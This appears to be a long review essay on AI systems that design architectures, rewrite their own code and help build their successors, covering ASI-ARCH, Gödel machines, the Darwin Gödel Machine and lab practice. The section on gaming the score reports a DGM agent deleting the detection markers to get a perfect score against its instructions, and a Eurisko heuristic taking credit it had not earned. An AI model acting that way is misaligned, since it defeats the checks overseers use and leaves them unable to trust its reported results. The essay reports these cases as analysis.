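FusionGatedFIRNet had a perplexity of 15.77 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet, so its loss was about 2.7% lower. If b is 0.1, DeltaNet would need roughly 1.3 times the computation to match that loss, or more if part of the loss is irreducible. The slower training could therefore cancel much of the gain. Xu and colleagues leave efficiency for future work, and better code might recover some of the speed.

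Small tests were again poor at ranking designs. The one with the best benchmark score at 20 million weights, HyenaMAFR, was unremarkable at 340 million. The best at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had been only slightly ahead of Gated DeltaNet at 20 million, and wasn't among the five designs scaled up to 1.3 billion.

### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to label the source of each component in all 1,773 designs. By this count, 51.7% of the ideas came from the library of human research, 38.2% came from the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 10.1% were original. Among the best 105 designs, the original share fell to 6.6% and the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. The best designs also relied more on familiar components, mainly convolutions and gates, and rarely used unusual ones such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

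The five finalists fit this description. Each sends information along several paths, such as a short-range convolution and DeltaNet's memory, and uses gates to mix the results. In FusionGatedFIRNet, every path has its own gate, so a local and a long-range path can both stay fully open. With a softmax, the gate values would have to add up to one, so opening one path further would partly close the others.

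Xu and colleagues defend the low originality as "exactly the behavior one would want" in a specialised field, arguing that human researchers also get their most reliable results by carefully changing proven techniques. This is a reasonable defence of the method. The transformer also consisted mostly of known parts, and ASI-ARCH arguably deserves some credit for the ideas it derived from its own experiments. But the transformer's combination of parts offered both parallel training and direct connections, while the case for ASI-ARCH's designs rests on slightly better scores.

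In a later experiment, an AI research tool compiled a replacement for the library of notes, and the search did about as well with it over 120 results. So people may not need to choose the papers, although people still wrote nearly all the research in them.

ASI-ARCH also summarised its findings about routing and gating as general rules and applied them to three other designs at 340 million weights. GLA gained 2.05 points on average, Mamba2 gained 0.35 and HGRN2 gained 0.14. GLA is closely related to DeltaNet. It also had the most room to improve, since even its improved version scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba2 and HGRN2. Xu and colleagues suggest that those two were already heavily optimised. GLA's gain is decent evidence that the rules apply beyond DeltaNet, but the other gains are small enough to be noise.

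Some researchers measure originality by comparing code. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, had a language model write image networks over 22 cycles and retrained it on the successful new ones. A filter that measures how much code two programs share accepted 455 architectures as absent from the original collection. This shows the model wasn't simply copying, but it is weaker evidence of new ideas, because two programs can look quite different and calculate nearly the same thing. The loop also changes the weights of the model that does the designing, whereas ASI-ARCH's designers learn only through stored notes.

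### Four other ways to organise the search

Other systems give language models different starting points and amounts of freedom. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, which imitates a research community, with separate agents to propose, review, program and test. AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, divides the work between a language model and a conventional search. EvoTreeNAD, by Yu and colleagues, develops family lines of image networks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch is much simpler. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, only three files matter: one that stays fixed, one with the training code that an AI agent edits, and one with a page of instructions that a person writes.

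| System | Starting point | What the models write | Budget | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-ARCH | DeltaNet | One attention layer | 1,773 designs at 20 million weights, five at 1.3 billion | 0.97 points above DeltaNet |
| Genesys | Known designs and 297 papers | The block that a language model repeats | 1,062 trained designs, 14 to 350 million weights | Ahead of GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine tests |
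| autoresearch | A working small language model | The training script | About 100 five-minute runs a night, around 50 million weights | From about 0.991 to 0.978 bits per byte |
| AgentNAS | The data for a task | A first network, then a search space around it | Up to 320 networks per task | Best on 11 of 17 tasks |
| EvoTreeNAD | Nothing but the task | Complete image networks | Up to 300 designs per run, best with 7 million weights | 2.05% error on CIFAR-10 |

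Genesys deals with faulty code by dividing each block into a tree of smaller units. An agent can replace one unit or combine units from two designs, and a program checks each unit as soon as another agent writes it. Suppose a model writes each unit of a ten-unit block correctly 80% of the time. Writing the whole block at once would succeed only about 11% of the time, but a model that rewrote only the failed units would finish after writing 12 or 13 units on average. Cheng and colleagues report that their method raised the rate of successful designs by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting.

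They also prove that any block with the required kind of input and output can be written as such a tree, so the tree doesn't rule out any design. People still set the training procedure and the overall form of the network, which is a stack of repeated blocks. To save computation, Genesys trains many designs at the smallest size and fewer at each larger size. Winning six tests out of nine is a modest result for the best of more than 1,000 designs, since a fair coin gives at least six heads in nine throws about a quarter of the time.

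In AgentNAS, the language model first designs a complete network, trying up to 160 candidates. It then turns parts of the best one into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight alternatives. An evolutionary search explores the resulting 10¹⁸ or so combinations, roughly as many as in the DARTS space. On Spherical, an image-classification task, the search reduced the error of the model's own network from 45.08% to 38.71%, but it didn't help on two other tasks. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model improved its designs quickly and then levelled off, while the conventional search could still find better combinations of the same parts. The main results come from one run per task. For seven of the tasks, the model had no description of the subject, so it was less likely to be recalling a known solution.

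EvoTreeNAD keeps every design in a family tree and extends the most promising branch. It judges a branch by the average of its best members. If four related designs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system counts the top half, the branch scores 0.85. The two failures don't lower the score the way they would in an ordinary average, but a single lucky success isn't enough for a high score. In runs of 100 designs on CIFAR-10, this rule led to an average accuracy of 97.25%, compared with 96.71% when designs were generated independently.

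EvoTreeNAD starts without a network, but its language models were trained on a great deal of text about how to build one. AutoML-Zero, which had no such knowledge, needed years of computing to arrive at a two-layer network, while EvoTreeNAD's best search used 0.63 GPU-days. The models' prior knowledge probably explains most of that difference. Language models have greatly reduced the computing these searches use and removed the need to write a menu, but results on this test have hardly improved in seven years. EvoTreeNAD's error is 2.05%, compared with 2.08% for ProxylessNAS, a 2019 search method.

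### Does freedom to edit the code help?

Karpathy's autoresearch scores each change in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions. The agent keeps changes that lower the score and discards the rest. Because every run lasts five minutes, a bigger network must improve the score enough to make up for its slower training, and the agent tends to discard designs that learn slowly but would do better in a longer run. The blog VibeCodeHQ reports that Karpathy left the agent running for about 48 hours on a 12-layer model, and that it found about 20 improvements, all of which also worked on a 24-layer model. This is encouraging, though doubling the depth is a small step towards the size of commercial models.

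*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the loop with older tuning methods. Each method ran three times, for 24 hours each time. Some methods could change only 14 settings taken from Karpathy's script, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, while others could rewrite any of the training code. The scores below are averages of the best results.

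| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting point | | about 0.991 |
| Language model (Qwen, 27 billion weights) | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Language model (Qwen, 27 billion weights) | any code | 0.9814 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 4.6) | any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a statistical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with CMA-ES, another statistical method | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

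TPE, a statistical search method, models which values tend to appear in good runs and uses no knowledge of neural networks. By adjusting 14 settings, it matched one of the strongest language models of early 2026, which could rewrite anything in the script, including the architecture and the learning rule. The freedom to rewrite the script therefore gave no measurable advantage over TPE in this test. It did work better than having a language model only pick settings, which did worse than random search. The best result came from giving the language model TPE's running summary of the search, which suggests that language models have extensive knowledge of networks but are poor at keeping track of hundreds of results.

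Free editing may still be useful despite this result. A five-minute run on a 50-million-weight model may have little room for a better architecture. Editing also worked much better with stronger models, while a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights achieved almost nothing with it. But the test is a good reason not to assume that an agent with access to the whole program has used that access well.

Gains in similar loops have mostly come from changes to a training recipe. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents with different specialities that improved all three recipes they were given, with no human intervention during the search. One agent traced a slowdown to the software that calculates attention.

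Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, restate Karpathy's loop in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the current code and the history of experiments, an action is an edit, and the reward depends on how much the edit lowers the score. The rewards are supposed to update the agent's weights, so that it becomes a better researcher as it works. They claim that the score fell from 2.847 to 2.681 bits per byte in 101 experiments. The agent raised a learning rate, rescaled attention's queries and keys, changed a training schedule and increased the number of layers from 12 to 14.

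There are good reasons to distrust these figures. The paper claims to have retrained Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, and lists "Claude AI" as an author employed by DeepMind. Its starting score is nearly three times the usual one for this task, and its formal definition of the reward has the wrong sign, so it would penalize the agent for improving. Its proof of convergence is correct but weak. A loop that keeps its best result can't get worse, and it will eventually reach the best design available to it if it always has some fixed chance of improving. The proof doesn't establish how good that design would be or how long the search would take.

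### Steering a model away from familiar designs

Yoshimura and colleagues give the language model less control than most of these systems do, because language models tend to produce familiar patterns. In their system, LLMasTool, an ordinary algorithm selects the kind of edit and where to make it, based partly on which edits have worked before. The language model only fills in the details. Some prompts leave it very few choices, and others steer it away from the patterns it usually produces.

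The test used a small image network, trained for a single pass through the data, with 100 new designs per method. The original network classified 24.21% of images correctly. Letting a language model rewrite the code raised accuracy to 28.62%. Requiring the model to choose an explicit edit, such as swapping one module for another, raised it to 33.44%, and the full method reached 40.78%.

That supports the argument for tighter control, but much of the improvement depended on access to a larger collection of human designs. LLMasTool draws on 1,422 modules from public software libraries. When Yoshimura and colleagues restricted it to basic parts and those of the starting network, accuracy fell to 33.21%. Their language model was also small, with 8 billion weights, and a stronger one might need less steering. The networks had at most 2 million weights.

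### How deep the changes go

ASI-ARCH provides the best evidence for a change that goes beyond adjusting settings. Its finalists rearrange known parts and add new ways of mixing signals inside a layer, and they worked in language models with 1.3 billion weights. They pass the search-space test because DeltaNet's template didn't include those routing schemes. They do less well on recombination, because nearly all their parts are familiar and the combinations have no clear new property beyond better scores. The evidence on scale is limited, since each design had only one run at a size far below that of commercial models, and the baselines didn't include an ordinary transformer.

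None of these systems has produced a learning rule that replaced the standard one, or a new kind of system comparable to AlphaGo Zero's pairing of a neural network with search. None of the new architectures has replaced the models that design them, either. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 wrote most of ASI-ARCH's designs, and the 1,773 experiments did not change either model.

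## Programs that rewrite their own code

Unlike ASI-ARCH, some programs rewrite their own code, so a good change may help them make the next one. Researchers have tried to build such programs since the late 1970s.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Eurisko after his earlier program, AM, stopped producing interesting new concepts. AM explored elementary mathematics with about 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. It began with sets and got as far as prime numbers. But the heuristics that suited sets helped little in number theory, and AM couldn't write new ones.

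Eurisko could rewrite its own heuristics because it stored each one in the same form as any other concept, as a record with separate slots for its conditions, its actions and a number for its worth. One heuristic could change another, or itself, by loosening a condition, for example. Heuristics that led to useful results gained worth, and Eurisko then used them more often.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on warships under long, complicated rules. The program tested designs in simulated battles, and Lenat regularly weeded out its poorer ideas. Their fleet, mostly slow and heavily armed ships, won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again using Eurisko. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

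Self-modification also let one of Eurisko's heuristics receive credit for discoveries it had not made. The heuristic, which Eurisko had written, looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of rules responsible for them. Its worth rating rose almost to the maximum. Lenat responded by preventing the program from modifying part of its code.

Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained why progress had slowed. AM had done well because its programming language, Lisp, was close to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful concept. But heuristics took more code to express, and a small change to that code usually produced nonsense. Eurisko avoided this by using a vocabulary of slots that people had designed to make small changes meaningful, but people also had to extend that vocabulary. Lenat decided that the program lacked general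 knowledge, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter everyday facts by hand. He did not publish Eurisko's code, so other researchers could not check how much it had done alone.

### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a much stricter test for self-modification than Eurisko's worth scores. A Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for a new program together with a proof that the machine should switch to it. The new program may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

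The machine's aim is to maximise its expected future reward, or utility:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E stands for the expected value. The machine switches programs only if it can prove this inequality for some time t₁:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

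Setting the switchbit to 1 hands control to the new program. If it stays at 0, the machine keeps running its current program, including its search for better rewrites.

Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds a program that would earn 12 points an hour but wouldn't search for further improvements, so switching now is worth 1,200 points. If its current search would find a 16-point program after 20 hours, waiting is worth 200 + 1,280 = 1,480 points, and the machine should keep searching. If finding that program would take 70 hours, waiting is worth 700 + 480 = 1,180 points, and the machine should switch now.

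Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal because the right-hand side already includes every alternative that the machine might find by waiting. A method that accepted each improvement it found could get stuck with a poor one. But the result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and the change is optimal only relative to those axioms and the search the machine started with, so the new program may not be the best one possible.

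Useful proofs are very hard to get. The axioms have to describe the hardware, the initial software and what is known about the environment. Axioms can describe a processor exactly, but nobody has axioms from which to prove that a language model will fix more bugs with a new search tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a tool may help one model and confuse another.

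The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less time. In the simplest version, a program 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the total time. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would need about 40 trillion years to give that program a single step. A Gödel machine could rewrite its searcher to make it faster, but it would have to find the first proof with the original searcher.

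Finally, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems too quick, since people improve software all the time by trying a change and measuring the result, without proving anything.

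### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when a system that acts only on proofs builds a successor that does the same. Suppose AI 1.0 takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build AI 2.0, which would follow the same rule but think faster. AI 1.0 can't list everything its successor will do, so it must prove in general that any action AI 2.0 proves safe really is safe. If both use T, AI 1.0 must prove in T that whatever T proves is true.

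Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that T can prove "if T proves p, then p" only for statements p that T proves anyway. The argument supposes that T does prove "if T proves p, then p" and continues like this:

1. There is a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then p". (Gödel's methods make such self-reference possible.)
2. If T proves L, it also proves "T proves L". Putting the two together, it proves p. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves p".
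3. By the supposition, T also proves "if T proves p, then p". It therefore proves "if T proves L, then p".
4. That sentence is L, so T proves L.
5. By step 2, T proves p.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. If T could prove that the hypothesis is true if T proves it, then T could prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove anything, including 0 = 1.

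AI 1.0 can still verify a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor could only verify one that uses an even weaker system, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. It affects successors whose future decisions depend on proofs that nobody has seen yet. It doesn't prevent every self-modification, since a system may be able to compare two versions of a fixed calculation directly.

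Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs too. The other proposals limit the machine's freedom, give up part of the usual logic, or give up certainty. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. It also describes endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the problem.

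A system that reasons with probabilities may not need a proof that its successor is always right. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system that weighs informal arguments could plausibly rely on its own conclusions, though how it would work is still unclear. These ideas are some way from a working self-improving program. The programs researchers have built since 2023 avoid the obstacle by not proving anything, so they lack the guarantee a proof would give.

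### From proofs to test scores

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improves a set of other programs. With GPT-4 as the language model, the improvers got better and also worked on tasks outside the original set, but they got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

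The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the idea to coding agents, language models in a scaffold that lets them read, edit and run code. Its first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round, DGM chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting child then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

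High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but the chance falls with each working child they already have. In a simplified version, an agent's weight would be its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children would get a weight of 0.1, while one that solves 30% and has none would get 0.3. Every agent keeps some chance, because a change that lowers the score may be the basis for a later success. This happened twice in the ancestry of DGM's best agent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

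Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set gain of 16.5 points is large, but results on the search tasks overstated it by nearly half, as expected when a search keeps its highest scorer.

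Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM with parts of it switched off. In one version, the first agent made all the changes, so agents that got better at coding never got to modify other agents. That version improved at first and then levelled off. The other version had no archive, and each new agent replaced the last, so a bad change made later improvements harder. Both versions did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The first comparison is more relevant here because it suggests that some of the gain came from agents getting better at changing agents. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and was expensive, which limits how often anyone can repeat the test.

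The useful changes were mostly practical. DGM added ways to view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also had the agent attempt a task several times and use another model call to choose the best answer. Repeated attempts can raise a score a lot without improving the model. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of solving a task, three attempts and a perfect judge would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real attempts tend to fail on the same tasks and real judges make mistakes, so this doesn't explain DGM's whole gain, but some of it probably came from doing more work on each task.

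### Gaming the score, and faults in SWE-bench

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to try to reduce a type of hallucination in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never ran. They detected these false claims using special markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, though its instructions forbade this. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic had used a similar shortcut. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop DGM, reports that two years of work on such systems also produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use.

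SWE-bench itself had faults. DGM used SWE-bench Verified, a version from which people had removed tasks that seemed unsolvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

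These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they matter less for the comparison between DGM's first and best agents. Both used the same model, so any memorized solutions were available to both, though better editing tools might have made those solutions easier to use. Polyglot is a useful second test because it is less well known and less likely to be in the training data. The agent that DGM developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

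### Does the skill of improving improve?

DGM relies on the assumption that agents that code better are also better at rewriting themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best result any of its descendants reached. For DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Agents that coded well were therefore only slightly more likely than poor coders to have successful descendants.

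The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the combined record of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 8 of 40. Their combined record is 20 of 60, or 33%. Agent B has solved 9 of 20, but its descendants have solved 33 of 60, for a combined record of 42 of 80, or 53%. DGM would tend to favour A, while HGM favours B. The combined record had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

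Starting from the same agent, HGM reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and DGM reached 53.3%. The difference is only two tasks and could easily be luck. The difference in computation is more convincing, since HGM used 517 processor-hours and DGM used 1,231. SICA, another self-editing agent, reached 50.0%, but its queries became too long for the model, and the repeated errors stopped it less than halfway through its budget. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA always makes its best agent so far the next improver, which is the kind of choice HGM is designed to avoid.

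HGM is better at finding families of agents that improve, but this doesn't show that the agents got better at making improvements. A family can have a good record simply because it began with a good coder. To separate skill at coding from skill at making improvements, researchers need to give an old and a new improver the same job.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did that in *Hyperagents*. They noticed that DGM could not change one important part of itself, the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. They let hyperagents develop on two jobs, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Then they froze each resulting meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to improve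 an agent at the new job of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems.

| Improver | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0 |
| Agent from a version of DGM adapted by hand to the first two jobs | 0 |
| Evolved hyperagent | 63 percentage points |
| Evolved meta agent with the original task agent | 62 percentage points |
| Original meta agent with the evolved task agent | 10 percentage points |

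This is good evidence that skill at making improvements can grow and carry over to another subject. Almost all of the benefit came with the meta agent. The evolved meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. In one stored note, for example, a meta agent recorded that a change had made a harsh paper reviewer too lenient, so that it now accepted 94% of papers, and planned a stricter rule.

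The size of the gain is misleading, though. The original grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the 63 points came from fixing that. The advantage also shrank when the original hyperagent could rewrite itself. After 200 rounds on the grading job, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.64 for hyperagents that had practised on the earlier jobs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown accelerating improvement. People still chose the tasks, the evaluator and the rule for selecting parents, and the language model stayed the same.

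Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) go further in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, judging that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The hyperagents are probably the best candidates for an exception, but they ran only in controlled experiments.

DGM and HGM base each edit on one failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If two failed tasks depend on only one common part of the scaffold, a shared fault is likely to be in that part. With the model fixed, the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. But researchers added these comparisons to the improver, just as researchers redesigned AlphaZero to make MuZero, so the system doesn't show that an agent can invent a better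 way to improve itself.

### How much a better model would give anyway

DGM, HGM, the hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine all rewrite the scaffold and leave the model alone. A stronger model might have delivered the same gain with no self-modification. These SWE-bench results from DGM and HGM help to separate the two effects:

| System | Model | Tasks | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
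| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM | o3-mini | 200 | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| HGM | GPT-5 mini | all 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not improve the score of DGM's first scaffold, but it raised the evolved scaffold's score by 9.5 points. A crude scaffold can evidently limit a good model's performance. The evolved scaffold also improved the results of models that had not been used to develop it, so DGM's changes were not merely tricks that suited Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

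In the 60-task experiment, Wang and colleagues took their first agent from DGM's published code. With GPT-5 mini, a newer model, it solved 40% of the tasks before any self-modification. The change of model seems to have produced about two-thirds of the gain that DGM needed 80 rounds to achieve, although the sets of tasks were not identical. On all 500 tasks, also with GPT-5 mini, HGM's first agent scored higher than DGM's best, and self-modification added only 8.2 points.

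Wang and colleagues also tested both kinds of change on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. The evolved scaffold raised GPT-5 mini's score from 44.0% to 49.0%. Using the same scaffold with the full GPT-5 raised it to 57.3%. In this test, switching to the better model raised the score more than self-modification did, and it required no search.

The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42.5 points with a 2026 model on a different benchmark, which is a reason not to generalise too far from this. Liu and colleagues also put a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, into the finished scaffold and got 96.9%, only 3.6 points more. But so few Polyglot tasks were left to solve that there was little room for a bigger difference between the models.

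*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) presents a similar system and describes it as limited to selecting among behaviours that its frozen model already produces. A scaffold can still combine many steps that a model can already take into a result that the model couldn't reach in one step, just as tree search added over 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network without changing its weights. But if the model never takes a necessary step, however the scaffold prompts it, rearranging its calls won't supply that step. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting DGM rewrite the training script of its own model, which could remove this limit, but they left that for later because training such models takes so much computation.

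## Frontier models at work on their successors

The companies that make the largest language models already pay for the kind of training that the Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves for later, and they now use each model to help develop the next. This is the closest current practice comes to AI 1.0 building AI 2.0, though people still take part at every step.

### One development cycle

Work on a new model consists of many small cycles. A researcher has an idea, such as a new kind of practice problem or a different mix of training text. Someone writes the code and tries it in a small experiment. Ideas that work go into a full training run. After the trained model is tested, people decide what to do with it.

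AI has changed the middle of this cycle more than the beginning or end. People still choose most of the questions, and OpenAI says of its research systems that "people still set our research priorities". Coding has changed the most. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

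Faster coding also means more experiments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what one Anthropic researcher told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Coding a single idea used to take up to two days, so some experiments were never run, but with AI assistance researchers now try far more experiments. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, though, and the researcher still has to decide what to try next.

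In the full training run, AI mostly helps by making the software faster. Anthropic's staff also described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. Computers can automatically score many of the tests run after training, at least where the answers are clear, but people choose which tests matter.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, and staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work. A new model can therefore start helping to develop its successor well before the public hears of it.

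### AlphaEvolve and 1% of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is the clearest published case of a model speeding up the training of its own model family (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the result. Google's Gemini language models then read some of the best programs so far and propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each edited program, and stores the good ones for use in later proposals.

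One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Large grids of numbers don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so the software cuts them into tiles and multiplies them one at a time. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but making them too small wastes time on moving data. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a better one. The new rule made the software 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

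If the 23% speedup means that piece ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19%. For this to cut total training time by 1%, the piece must have taken up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by a day. Google could instead keep the run at 100 days and use about 1% more effective computation. On the simple loss curve with b at 0.1, that would lower the model's loss by 0.1%. The next Gemini would be better at proposing edits, but not noticeably so in practice. If every generation found another 1%, effective computation would double after 69 generations, or about 35 years at two generations a year.

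AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of the attention operation by up to 32.5%, simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule sped up Gemini's matrix multiplications without changing the network's architecture or, apart from rounding, its answers. People chose the bottleneck and wrote the evaluator, and improvements to the rule must stop once it is close to the best that the chip allows.

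### What the laboratories count

Anthropic's figure of 80% comes from *When AI builds itself*, an essay it published in June 2026. The essay also reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If both figures measure code in the same way, people wrote up to 1.6 times the earlier daily total. Claude's code therefore seems to have mostly added to human code rather than replaced it.

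An increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much the eightfold increase in code might raise a researcher's total output. If each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone more than double output in every economic model Kwa tried. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

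A simple formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose research output is the square root of the product of code and all other work. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If language models use twice as many lines as people to do the same job, useful code has only quadrupled, and output doubles. If most of the extra code goes into little-used tools, output rises even less.

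In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings, so they could have inflated the result by overrating Claude's part. A newer model might also rate the same work differently.

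An index like this can also rise without Claude taking over any of people's existing work. Suppose a company has 100 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then makes small projects so easy that the staff start 34 more, all led by Claude, its share becomes 35 out of 134, which is also 26%. That would still be real progress, but people would lead the same 99 projects as before. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on how the index weights large and small projects.

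In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data from one company is a weak basis for this forecast, particularly if Claude took on the easiest work first.

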